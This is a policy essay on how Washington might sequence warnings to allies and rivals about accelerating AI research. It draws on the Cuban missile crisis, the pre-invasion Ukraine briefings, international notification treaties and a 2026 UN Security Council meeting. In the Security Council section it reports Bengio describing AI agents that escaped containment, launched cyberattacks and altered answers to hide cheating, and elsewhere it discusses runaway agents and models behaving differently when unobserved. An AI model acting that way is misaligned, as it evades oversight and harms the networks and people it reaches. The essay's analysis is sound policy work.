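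The other briefings were rushed and disorganized. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, Washington had no ambassador in place in Paris or Ottawa and had to find substitutes. In London, officials had promised Bruce a draft of the speech by noon so that Macmillan could send Kennedy his ideas. *Excerpt from Ambassador Bruce's diary, October 21–25* (1962) records that it arrived at about 7 p.m., and only because the British passed on a copy they had received through Macmillan's private channel to Kennedy. Bruce called this a "humiliation".

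Acheson had only the first part of the speech when he saw de Gaulle. He read extracts from that part to the North Atlantic Council at 10 p.m. Paris time, according to a CIA officer's report, the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, November 14*. An hour later, in Washington, Rusk gave Dobrynin the whole text and refused to answer questions about it, according to Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962). The US embassy in Moscow delivered a copy at almost the same time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. The Soviet Union thus had the complete speech before many NATO members did.

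The allies did little to check the evidence. De Gaulle said that France would not object, and only then looked at the photographs. He studied them through a reading glass, and the CIA officer saw no sign of doubt. The Council saw only a map. Two days later, the officer privately briefed a sceptical columnist at *Le Monde* and conceded that neither of them had the expertise to tell whether the terrain was Cuban. The columnist decided to believe him anyway, because Fidel Castro had just complained that American aircraft were flying over Cuba, and he found an adversary's complaint more convincing than anything an American official could tell him.

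There is better evidence that allies can improve a message. The draft speech accused Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, of a "dishonest and dishonorable" statement to Kennedy. Diefenbaker called the words provocative and asked for them to be removed, and Merchant promised to pass the request on urgently. Kennedy did not use them in the speech he delivered. His staff were still editing and may have cut the phrase for their own reasons, but two hours was enough time for an ally to spot it.

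Most allies had no time to prepare their defences. The Belgian representative on the Council had heard on the radio that NATO's commander had put its forces on alert without asking the members, and he complained sharply, with Dutch support. Both withdrew the complaint when they learned that the order only urged vigilance. The Belgian then noticed that he had 20 minutes left to warn his government about the speech, and moved to adjourn.

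### The objection that nobody was really consulted

These briefings resembled consultation in some ways. Kennedy's letters invited Macmillan to discuss the situation and expressed interest in de Gaulle's views. But Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. According to the French record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between General Charles de Gaulle and Dean Acheson, Elysee Palace, Paris* (1962), de Gaulle said he appreciated the message although it was "a notification and not a consultation".

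Kennedy kept French support during the Cuban missile crisis. De Gaulle thought a threatened country had the right to defend itself, and on 27 October he promised that France would be at America's side if the crisis led to war, according to the State Department's *Telegram 1970 from Paris, October 27*. Adenauer backed Kennedy even sooner. He declared Kennedy "absolutely right" before he had seen the evidence, according to *Telegram 1199 from Bonn, October 22*.

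Diefenbaker was much harder to win over. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of conversation between Canadian Prime Minister Diefenbaker and Merchant, October 22*, he asked how Washington could impose a blockade before going to the United Nations, and remarked that an American election was approaching. He softened after seeing the photographs. Merchant left expecting his strong support, but noted that Diefenbaker had avoided any commitment.

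Diefenbaker then proposed that independent UN inspectors examine the missile sites, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *John Diefenbaker with John Kennedy*. This annoyed Kennedy, and it suggested that the American evidence still needed checking. Kennedy had also asked him to raise Canada's forces to the DEFCON 3 alert level, and Diefenbaker deliberated for several days. The delay probably did limited military harm, because his defence minister, Douglas Harkness, defied him and raised the alert himself, as Valour Canada's *Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. But when Washington most wanted to look united with its allies, it lacked clear public backing from the neighbour with which it ran a joint air-defence command, and the Canadian government was itself divided.

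Late notice only partly explains why Canada held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Valour Canada blames it, and Diefenbaker did take it as a personal slight, but he and Kennedy already disliked each other. Moat's *John Diefenbaker and the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the air-defence agreement was vague about what each country owed the other. De Gaulle and Adenauer also heard after the decision, and neither held back. Late notice seems to have done the most damage where trust was already low. This complicates the advice to bring in an independent-minded ally, who needs to be told early enough to influence the decision.

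### The reply from secrecy and speed

The Canadians were still unhappy in December. *Memorandum From Livingston T. Merchant to Secretary of State Rusk* describes a lunch at which a Canadian diplomat told Merchant that Diefenbaker was seriously concerned about the lack of "genuine consultation", and that even a few more hours would have helped. Merchant answered that Washington could not both achieve surprise and consult all its friends well in advance. He added that an earlier trip would have meant arriving without the full speech.

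The point about the speech is weak, since Bruce briefed Macmillan without it and Acheson had only part of it when he saw de Gaulle. The point about surprise is much stronger, because if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had learned of the plan on Saturday, he could have spoken first and made the blockade look like the provocation. The White House feared this on Monday afternoon, when it heard that Moscow would make an important statement, but the statement was only Gromyko's farewell.

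More consultation could also have brought Kennedy conflicting advice. Diefenbaker's foreign minister wanted to go to the Security Council first. Macmillan urged caution, according to the historian Max Hastings in the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover*. The State Department's *Telegram 1205 from Bonn, October 24* reports that by the evening of 23 October Adenauer had decided the blockade was too weak and was urging Washington to do more. If Kennedy had consulted all three governments on Saturday, he might still have been negotiating with them on Monday.

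But secrecy is a better reason for telling few governments than for telling them so late. Merchant told Diefenbaker that Washington had not considered the evidence incontrovertible until a day or two after Kennedy met Gromyko on Thursday 18 October, which left at least two days before the speech. Kennedy trusted Ormsby Gore with the secret for more than a day, and these records show no sign that it leaked. Kennedy could probably have asked Macmillan the same question on Saturday, when the answer might still have changed the plan.

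Washington would need surprise less with a Warning, because restricting a company's training run does not depend on catching Beijing unprepared. It would still want to keep the details of the speed-up from spies, but the company's own staff could leak the news regardless of what London did. The evidence would also be harder to share than in 1962, when Kennedy's envoys could lay photographs on a desk and explain them in 20 minutes. British experts would need access to a private company's systems, and arranging that could easily take up the four days unless the two governments and the company had agreed on it beforehand.

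## The case for briefing a wider coalition before the rival

The argument for briefing some thirty governments before telling Beijing is that Washington will soon need help from many of them, and that they will be readier to give it if they hear the news from Washington. Two or three close allies can check the evidence behind a Warning but can't do much about its consequences. In the Monday scenario, London and Canberra have no say over Dutch exports of chipmaking machines, can't protect South Korea's power grid from runaway AI agents, and can't answer for Germany if Chinese diplomats ask Berlin whether it believes the Americans.

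### What a larger group can do

Much of the practical power over advanced AI comes from control of the chip supply. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) lists the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel as the dominant hardware suppliers outside China. Washington would need most of them to slow the training of new models everywhere, or to threaten Beijing with tighter limits on chips. A British promise not to host a paused American training run also achieves little if the company can move the run to Norway or Japan.

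NATO and the Asian treaty allies include neither Taiwan nor Israel. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so any agreement on chip supply would be weak without it. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and would take particular offence if Taiwan heard first.

More governments would also have time to search their networks for intruding agents, and one of them might find evidence that Washington lacks.

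A broad group would make the American position harder to dismiss. If the president pauses a training run and asks Beijing to do the same, Chinese officials can portray a request backed only by London and Canberra as the work of an English-speaking club. They would find that harder if Germany, South Korea and Turkey had been able to amend the request, since all three have their own interests in China and sometimes disagree with Washington. Fairness is another reason to brief more countries. Kumari (2026) warns in *AI slow down* that other countries could lose influence over the rules for AI if the two leading powers treat it mainly as a race.

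The strategic benefit is that Beijing would face a position the coalition had already agreed on. Suppose instead that Washington briefs Beijing on Friday without having told Berlin. On Saturday a Chinese diplomat could tell the German government that the Americans have invented an emergency to justify new chip controls, and could offer better trade terms to countries that stay out. German officials would have no American account to check this against, and they would resent hearing the news from Beijing. The diplomat would achieve much less if those officials had already seen the evidence and helped write the proposal.

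### Who would belong to the coalition

People who call for a coalition on AI disagree about who should belong to it. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote an essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. His co-authors include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. They want the United States and its partners to work together to assess two dangers: hostile use of the most advanced models, and loss of control over a highly capable one. They also suggest that governments prepare a "playbook" of options for recursive self-improvement, the loop behind AI acceleration.

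The coalition doing this work would be small, starting from the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes and adding members on their merits. Even extending it to the rest of the Five Eyes "should not be an automatic reflex". The proposal leaves open whether to invite other allies, a choice it describes as likely to be among the hardest. Caution is justified because the evaluators might have to build models designed to do terrible harm in order to learn how an enemy would use them. Wider circles of countries would receive the resulting guidance and standards.

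Zelikow and colleagues do not say whom to tell first. Applied to the Monday scenario, their design supports giving the other governments the conclusions while letting only British and American experts examine the company's measurements. They also give an unusual reason to think beyond national interest. The leading companies employ people from many countries, and enough of those people must believe that the work makes more than one country safer. A researcher who thought Washington was hiding a speed-up for its own advantage might well leak it.

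*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a coalition that consists first of companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposes three steps to slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. None of these steps is a briefing from one government to another, though evaluators already inside a company could help allies judge a Warning quickly.

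An earlier proposal by Amodei gives governments a larger role. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it would let them block or reverse a model's deployment if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk. One of the four risks it covers is automated research that could speed up the other three. A coalition with a Warning could adopt a common rule of this kind, which would be more useful than a joint statement of concern.

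Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomatic forum AI Safety Connect, argues in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that middle powers that neither Washington nor Beijing controls should pool their research institutes, computing budgets and expertise. Some call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Pooling would let these countries share the cost of training models and give them a stronger claim to help verify any agreement.

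Their computing power would not give them much leverage. By Miailhe's figures, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea probably have more leverage through their positions in the chip supply. Miailhe also points to a network of AI safety institutes, now managed from Britain, whose members include France, Japan, South Korea, Kenya and Singapore. The institutes' staff could probably understand a company's research measurements better than most foreign ministries could. But Kenya and Singapore are not treaty allies, so a group chosen for loyalty would leave them out.

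### When China would come in

Amodei's three steps come closest to putting the wider coalition before the rival. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the United States would widen its lead over the next three to five years, partly through chip controls and protection against model theft, to gain more room to negotiate with Beijing. The two sides would begin with narrow agreements, such as banning AI help with biological weapons and requiring tests before powerful models are released, and might later agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.

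But this order is for negotiations that take years, so a president could follow the whole plan and still tell Beijing about a Warning on the first day. Amodei also says that governments and companies need not take the steps strictly in order.

The other proposals give even less support to making China wait. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It recommends diplomatic channels on AI "with allies and China" that would cover the possible arrival of AGI, without ranking one before the other. IFP, another American think tank, recommends that the US and China jointly write guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability, while countries with national AI institutes work on guidelines for automated research.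 Miailhe wants a US-China channel on loss of control and recursive self-improvement alongside the middle powers' collaboration.

Zelikow and colleagues would exclude China from the small defence circle but welcome it into a broader group of hardware suppliers if it created its own safety institute. They also want to keep it in the international scientific panel on AI safety. They cite the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent, since allies that plan their nuclear defence together also sit in it with other countries. They would not start with a universal arrangement, citing the poor record of controls on biological and chemical weapons and the eighteen years Washington and Moscow took to reach a first nuclear agreement. These are good reasons not to wait for a world treaty, but weaker reasons to delay a message to Beijing, which would not have to sign anything to receive it.

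CNAS also recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A coalition partner would surely want to know about such plans before joining an American approach to Beijing. Germany, for example, might support a shared limit on training but refuse to support sabotage, and it could hardly make that choice if Washington told it only about the limit.

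China's response to Amodei's essay gives some idea of how it might respond to a proposal that democracies had already agreed on. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the call to slow down as "fearmongering". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Scott Singer thinks the hostility reflects current geopolitics and could fade as Chinese companies see dangers in their own models. Beijing was also reacting to a public essay by an American executive, and it might respond better to a private offer from thirty governments.

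The coalition's offer would still need to include something Beijing wants. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. If he is right, a wider coalition matters a good deal, because China can evade an American restriction more easily when other suppliers have not joined it. But the coalition would also have to offer terms that did not make the American lead permanent, and Amodei's plan to widen the lead first makes such an offer harder to believe.

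### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the US government briefed a wide coalition about the danger. The Washington Post's *Road to War* (2022) reconstructs much of the sequence from interviews with officials.

In early October 2021, intelligence and military leaders told Joe Biden that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the G20 summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October, Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. He also sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow. On 2 and 3 November, Burns told Putin's senior advisers, and Putin himself by telephone, that Washington knew Russia's plans and would respond severely. That week, Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Volodymyr Zelensky at a climate conference in Glasgow.

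Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's ambassadors at the North Atlantic Council in mid-November, about two weeks after Putin heard from American officials. Several members doubted that Putin was seriously considering a large invasion of Ukraine, so the United States spent the following weeks sharing more intelligence to persuade them.

The public warnings began on 1 December, when Blinken said at a NATO meeting in Riga that the United States had evidence of Russian plans for aggressive action against Ukraine. Two days later the Washington Post published an American estimate that the attack could involve 175,000 troops. Biden called the British, French, German and Italian leaders on 6 December and spoke to Putin by video the next day, but he did not speak to the leaders of NATO's nine eastern members as a group until 9 December. In January and February, American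 officials also publicised alleged Russian plots to stage a pretext for war.

Washington also asked China to dissuade Putin from invading Ukraine. Edward Wong of the New York Times reported in *U.S. Officials Repeatedly Urged China to Help Avert War in Ukraine* (2022) that American officials held about half a dozen meetings with Chinese counterparts over three months and presented intelligence on the Russian build-up. The Chinese officials said they did not expect an invasion. After one exchange in December, Washington obtained intelligence that Beijing had passed the material to Moscow and said it would not obstruct Russia's plans.

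Three large allies heard first, Moscow heard within days, and much of the alliance received its full briefing only afterwards, so this was not a clean case of briefing the coalition before the rival. Washington had reason to hurry, because a threat delivered after Putin had made an irreversible decision would have been useless. Burns later said he had the impression that Putin had not yet made one.

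Washington also risked less by telling Moscow what it knew than it would by telling Beijing about AI acceleration. Putin already knew his own plans, so Burns revealed only how much the Americans had discovered. Telling Beijing would reveal an American development that it might know nothing about.

### What the breadth achieved

The early briefings helped the allies act together. American and European officials had been preparing sanctions since the previous autumn, so they could respond quickly when Russia attacked. Germany halted the approval of Nord Stream 2, a new gas pipeline from Russia, on 22 February. By 28 February, the United States, the European Union and their partners had frozen much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves, eventually about $300 billion, and had agreed to cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the international payments messaging system. Public disclosure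 also made it harder for Moscow to present the invasion as a response to Ukrainian aggression.

The effect of the briefings is hard to separate from the effect of the invasion itself. Images of Russian columns driving towards Kyiv would have united much of Europe even without months of warnings. The best evidence that preparation mattered is the speed and detail of the sanctions, which officials could not easily have improvised.

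The briefings failed to convince Paris and Berlin, although their leaders were among the first to hear. Britain and the Baltic states accepted the American assessment more readily than other European allies. French and German officials did not dispute the Russian build-up, but they could not see why Putin would try to occupy a country as large as Ukraine with the 80,000 to 90,000 troops then near the border. Many also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Washington shared its conclusions more freely than its sources, which made those doubts harder to settle. In March 2022 France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, admitted to *Le Monde* that the Americans had been right and said French analysts had thought a conquest would do Russia too much harm. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave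 by road.

Allies could divide in the same way over AI acceleration. French experts might accept that a company's models had improved at twice last year's pace and still doubt that the improvement would continue. In 2022 the invasion ended the argument in a morning, and sceptical governments could then use the plans they had helped to draft. A gradual speed-up might never produce an event that settles the question, so a coalition whose members prepared despite their doubts could remain divided for months.

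The warnings also failed to deter Putin. Burns found him confident that Ukraine was weak, that France and Germany were distracted by domestic politics and that Russia could withstand sanctions. By January, when NATO and Russia held talks in Brussels, Moscow had heard the threat from many governments together, and it still invaded. Burns arguably went too early, since he had no agreed allied package to present, but it seems more likely that Putin misjudged the war than that support from one more ally would have stopped him.

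### Delay, vague wording and bargaining

About six weeks passed between Biden's October briefing and Haines's meeting with NATO, even with a tested alliance and a familiar kind of threat. The president in the Monday scenario wants to decide by Friday. He could gain time to consult by ordering a temporary pause in the training run, although the pause itself might reveal that something had happened.

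Large groups tend to agree on wording that leaves out the details. In December 2021 both the G7 and the leaders of the European Union threatened Russia with "massive consequences and severe cost", without saying publicly what these would be. The vagueness was partly deliberate, because Washington did not want Moscow to prepare for particular sanctions, but the allies also disagreed. On 19 January 2022 Biden told reporters that a "minor incursion" might leave them arguing about how to respond, and within hours his staff clarified that any invasion would bring a severe response. On AI, if thirty governments said only that they "take recent developments seriously", they would alarm Beijing without telling it what they wanted.

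Some members will also demand concessions in return for their agreement. When the European Union banned Russian oil in June 2022, it exempted oil delivered by pipeline, largely because Hungary refused to agree otherwise. In negotiations over a limit on AI training, the Netherlands might ask for compensation for lost exports, Japan for access to the most capable American models, and France for an exemption for its own laboratories. Washington could reduce the bargaining by working outside NATO, so that no single member could block the result, but it would lose some of the unity that justified the wait.

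An agreed position is also hard to change. If Beijing replied with a reasonable counter-offer, such as a longer pause in return for fewer inspections, Washington would have to take it back to every government that had accepted the first version. The American negotiator could cite the coalition's position to resist bad terms, but might also have to refuse good ones because of it. Beijing would have more room to shape the agreement if Washington showed it a draft before the allies had agreed on a position.

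## The case for telling allies and rivals at the same time

Before the invasion of Ukraine, Washington briefed governments one after another for weeks, and much of NATO heard after Moscow did. With simultaneous notice in the Monday scenario, every capital would instead receive the same text at noon on Wednesday.

Telling allies and rivals at the same time removes one cause of mistrust. A rival that hears four days after Australia will wonder what the United States told Australia in the meantime. If every government gets the same text, including a list of recipients, Chinese diplomats can ask a friendly government, such as Spain's or Turkey's, for its copy and compare the two. That would reveal a second version of the notice, but not a phone call to Britain the night before.

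The other argument for telling allies and rivals together is that everybody is in danger. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If runaway AI agents can enter a hospital network in Chengdu as easily as one in Lyon, an alliance with the United States is a poor basis for deciding who hears first. But this argument is much more convincing for loss of control than for a speed-up that the company still controls, because a controlled speed-up would strengthen the United States, and China would have far more reason to fear that than Britain would.

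### Why it matters who knows that others know

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate, and the economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical definition in 1976. Common knowledge matters most when a government will act only if it expects others to act too.

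Suppose Beijing and Tokyo would each pause their largest training runs if they were at least 60% sure that the other would. Washington privately tells each of them that AI is accelerating. Each puts the chance that the other has also been told at 70%, and the chance that an informed government would want a pause at 80%. Multiplying the two gives 56%, so neither pauses. If Washington tells them together, each knows that the other has heard, so their confidence rises to 80% and both can pause, even though neither has learned anything more about AI.

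Even if Beijing knows that Tokyo has heard, it might still hesitate because it thinks Tokyo doesn't know that Beijing has heard too. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) models this kind of doubt. Two players want to take a risk only if they take it together. Their computers automatically confirm each message, then confirm the confirmation, and each message has a small chance of getting lost. The player whose computer sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived. In the model, that doubt is enough to stop rational players from ever taking the risk, however many confirmations they exchange.

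Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that real people would behave like this, and diplomats surely manage with a confirmation or two. Still, forty embassies that receive the same text separately can't be sure what the others have been told. A list of recipients would remove much of that uncertainty, and a joint meeting or a public statement would remove the rest.

Telling everyone at once can make it common knowledge that Washington has issued a Warning, but not that the Warning is true. Beijing could know that every government had heard it and still think the Americans had fooled them. Openness can also make concessions harder. In October 1962 Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev kept the promise secret, which spared Kennedy a quarrel with his allies. If thirty governments know that Washington has asked Beijing for a pause, Chinese leaders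 may refuse because they don't want to be seen obeying.

### Existing rules for warning friends and enemies

Governments have already agreed to warn one another, friendly or not, about several kinds of danger:

| | Nuclear accidents | Epidemics | Military exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | Vienna Document (2011 version) |
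| Trigger | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | An event that may be an international health emergency | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other thresholds |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the assessment | At least 42 days beforehand |
| First recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | World Health Organization (WHO) | All other participating states |
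| Content | Nature, time and place, then the cause, likely course and protective measures | Laboratory results, source of the risk, cases, deaths and health measures | Purpose, dates, area, command, troops and equipment |

The nuclear rule came out of a failure to warn other countries promptly. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but Moscow didn't announce an accident until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout that morning. Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) on 26 September, and China signed it that day. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of which are international organisations.

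The procedure has four steps:

1. The country where the accident happened tells the states that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and also tells the IAEA itself.
2. The IAEA immediately passes the notice on to all parties to the Convention, its own member states and any other state at risk.
3. The country promptly sends fuller data to the affected states and the IAEA. It need only send what it has at the time, and must add to it as the emergency develops. Other parties can get these data from the IAEA on request.
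4. An affected state may ask for more information or for consultations, and the country must respond promptly as far as is reasonably practicable.

Much of this would suit AI. The duty covers accidents at private companies, and a government can report before it has all the facts. Each party must also have a contact point available at all hours, which matters because noon in Washington in winter is 1 a.m. the next day in Beijing.

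The trigger in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident would be harder to adapt to AI. It depends on a physical release, which instruments can measure, and nobody has agreed on an equivalent measurement for AI research. The convention's list of covered activities also leaves out nuclear weapons, so states may report a weapons accident but have no duty to. A warning about AI that reveals a national advantage seems closer to a report about weapons than to one about a power station.

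The health rules deal better with uncertainty. A government has 48 hours to assess whether an urgent event has serious effects, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify the WHO within a day. It must always report a few diseases, including human influenza of a new subtype. A similar list could help officials decide when evidence of AI acceleration is strong enough to report.

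But unless the reporting country agrees, the WHO generally can't share a report with other governments until certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread or a declared emergency. In the meantime, it can use the report to verify the event and offer help.

The Vienna Document covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which include the United States and Russia but not China. It lets a state wait until an exercise begins to announce it if the troops involved had no advance notice, and Russia has often used this exemption. A separate procedure lets a state ask for an explanation of unusual military activity. Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask about the Russian build-up, and Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed.

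Of the three, only the Vienna Document requires the first notice to go to every participant at once, which is possible because armies plan exercises weeks ahead. For accidents and epidemics, speed matters more, and governments first notify a central organisation or whoever is in danger. But none of the rules lets a government tell its friends before its enemies. They are good precedents for treating rivals like other states, but weaker ones for telling everyone at once.

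### Swine flu in 2009 and Covid-19 in 2019

The health rules worked well in April 2009. American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in a Californian child on 15 April and in a second child, with no known link to the first, two days later. The United States reported both cases to the WHO on 18 April, before anyone knew whether the virus was dangerous. Both children recovered, but within a week scientists had tied the virus to a much larger outbreak in Mexico, and on 25 April the WHO declared an international emergency.

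Their prompt reports led China, Russia and other countries to restrict pork imports from parts of North America, although the WHO said properly cooked pork was safe. The pandemic also turned out milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of exaggerating. A government that reports AI acceleration on early evidence would risk similar accusations, as well as foreign retaliation that might go well beyond restricting imports of one product.

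Ten years later the same rules failed. A doctor in Wuhan reported unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials on 27 December 2019. The city's health commission posted a notice on its website on 31 December, and the WHO's office in China found it there. The WHO asked for verification on 1 January and got information from Chinese officials on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours. It alerted other governments on 5 January. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people, and the WHO waited until 30 January to declare an emergency. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the whole procedure had been too slow.

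The deadlines were the same in both cases, but officials differed in how willing they were to report bad news about their own country, and the regulations have no penalty for keeping quiet. The news still got out in 2019, as it had after Chernobyl, because doctors could post warnings online and Sweden could measure the radiation. Outsiders can't see a company's internal measurements, so a notification rule for AI would depend even more on goodwill.

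### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

Allies and rivals have already heard one warning about AI together. On 23 September 2026, France, as president of the UN Security Council that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Council had discussed AI more generally several times since 2023, including in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, according to *Aware but Unwired* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

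Amodei came closest to describing AI acceleration when he said by video that AI now writes most of his company's code. He expected the equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a data center" in another year or two, maybe less, if progress continued. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating.

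All three company heads who spoke wanted better reporting of incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for international mechanisms for reporting serious incidents, and the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Altman included incident reporting among the standards he wanted governments to set. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of the July attack, called for stronger monitoring and disclosure standards, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). In these accounts, nobody proposed a duty to report a research speed-up.

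The governments disagreed about what to do. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He preferred that countries share best practices and build their own expertise. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted governments to be able to see what AI companies were doing. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should set its own controls and that any dialogue should be inclusive, take place between governments and proceed by consensus.

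If Washington warned its friends first, Beijing could easily accuse it of forming a clique. A warning that China received at the same time as everyone else would be harder to attack. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, made a similar accusation in a speech that called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He attacked major powers that band together into a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and force others to take sides. Etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that he said such groups would split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, and that he urged caution with military AI to avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race. His complaint was about access to technology, and he did not say how a government should share a warning.

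The meeting was a nearly ideal way to create common knowledge, because the American, Chinese, Russian, British and French delegations heard the same words in the same room and could see each other listening. But it fell well short as a notification. The warnings came from businessmen and a scientist, and no government vouched for them. They included no new measurement that a ministry could check and no decision with a deadline. The American official in the room rejected the global controls that several speakers wanted, so a listener in Beijing might reasonably have concluded that American companies were worried and their government much less so.

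The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* notes that Washington and Beijing were meanwhile discussing their incident channel between themselves. The Council would also be an awkward place for a confidential Warning. A closed session would inform China and Russia but leave out Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, four of the allies Washington would most want to reach, because they have no seat on the Council this year. An open session would also inform the press.

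### What allies would lose

Simultaneous notice gives allies no advantage over rivals. Miliband told the UN Security Council that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove with the United States", according to the British foreign ministry's text of his speech, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (FCDO, 2026). British officials who had spent years helping to test American models could fairly ask why they had received the same notice at the same time as the Chinese embassy. Simultaneous notice would also fall short of the Committee of Three's standard of early discussion among allies.

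If Washington tells every government at once, nobody outside it can correct the message first, and any mistake reaches every capital together. In 1962 Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, spotted an insult in Kennedy's draft within two hours. On 4 June 2008 the Slovenian nuclear authority reported a coolant leak at the Krško power station to neighbouring countries on a form marked as an exercise, and then had to explain that the leak was real. The leak was minor and the confusion was brief. A false alarm about AI would be harder to take back, since Beijing might already have ordered its own laboratories to speed up.

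The hardest problem is what to put in the text. Washington might tell Beijing that automated research at an American company has sped up markedly, that it knows of no escaped AI agents, and that the president will decide on Friday whether to restrict the next training run. British experts could do very little with that. They would want to know which company it was, what it had measured, how the models behaved when nobody was watching, and what traces an escaped agent would leave on a network. Some of those details would also help a spy steal the model or a rival laboratory copy the method. Allies can't check the claim without them, but including them would give away part of the lead that Trump has said he wants to keep.

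### Sending the same notice, then briefing allies privately

Defenders of simultaneous notice can reply that allies could get the common text at noon with everyone else and a fuller briefing at two. The nuclear Convention also separates a short first notice from the detailed data that follow, and it lets the reporting country send some data in confidence. But under the Convention the detailed data go to the countries in the path of the fallout, whether or not they are friends, and other parties can ask for them. Washington would be choosing recipients by trust, so the Convention is a precedent for giving notice in two stages but not for reserving the second stage for allies.

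The private briefing also gives allies a version that rivals don't see, which simultaneous notice was meant to prevent. The damage probably depends on whether Washington admits to the briefing. Beijing already assumes that American and British intelligence officers talk to each other. If Washington states in the notice that some governments will receive technical details under existing security agreements, Chinese officials will wonder what those details are, but they won't have caught Washington in a lie. If Washington implies that nobody will hear more and a briefing then leaks, they will have good reason to distrust the next notice.

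Washington would also have to include in the common text everything another country needs for its own safety. It could reserve the training method for allies, but withholding the fact that agents had escaped, or how to recognise them, would make the notice deceptive.

The timing of London's briefing matters as much as its candour. If Washington briefs London on Tuesday, it is really telling close allies first, and Wednesday's simultaneous notice is a formality. If it briefs London on Wednesday afternoon, London can no longer change the notice but still has until Friday to change the president's decision, which is the more important question. That would be real consultation. Beijing would have the same two days to reply, and Washington would need to consider that reply seriously for the equal treatment to extend beyond the notice at noon on Wednesday.

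If allies and rivals are told at the same time, an ally cannot correct a bad sentence before Beijing reads it. The only remedy is to agree on the form of the notice in advance, as governments did for nuclear accidents. American, British and Chinese officials could decide what a notice must contain and define its terms without revealing anything about a particular laboratory. Both allies and Beijing would then have a say in the message before there was anything to report.

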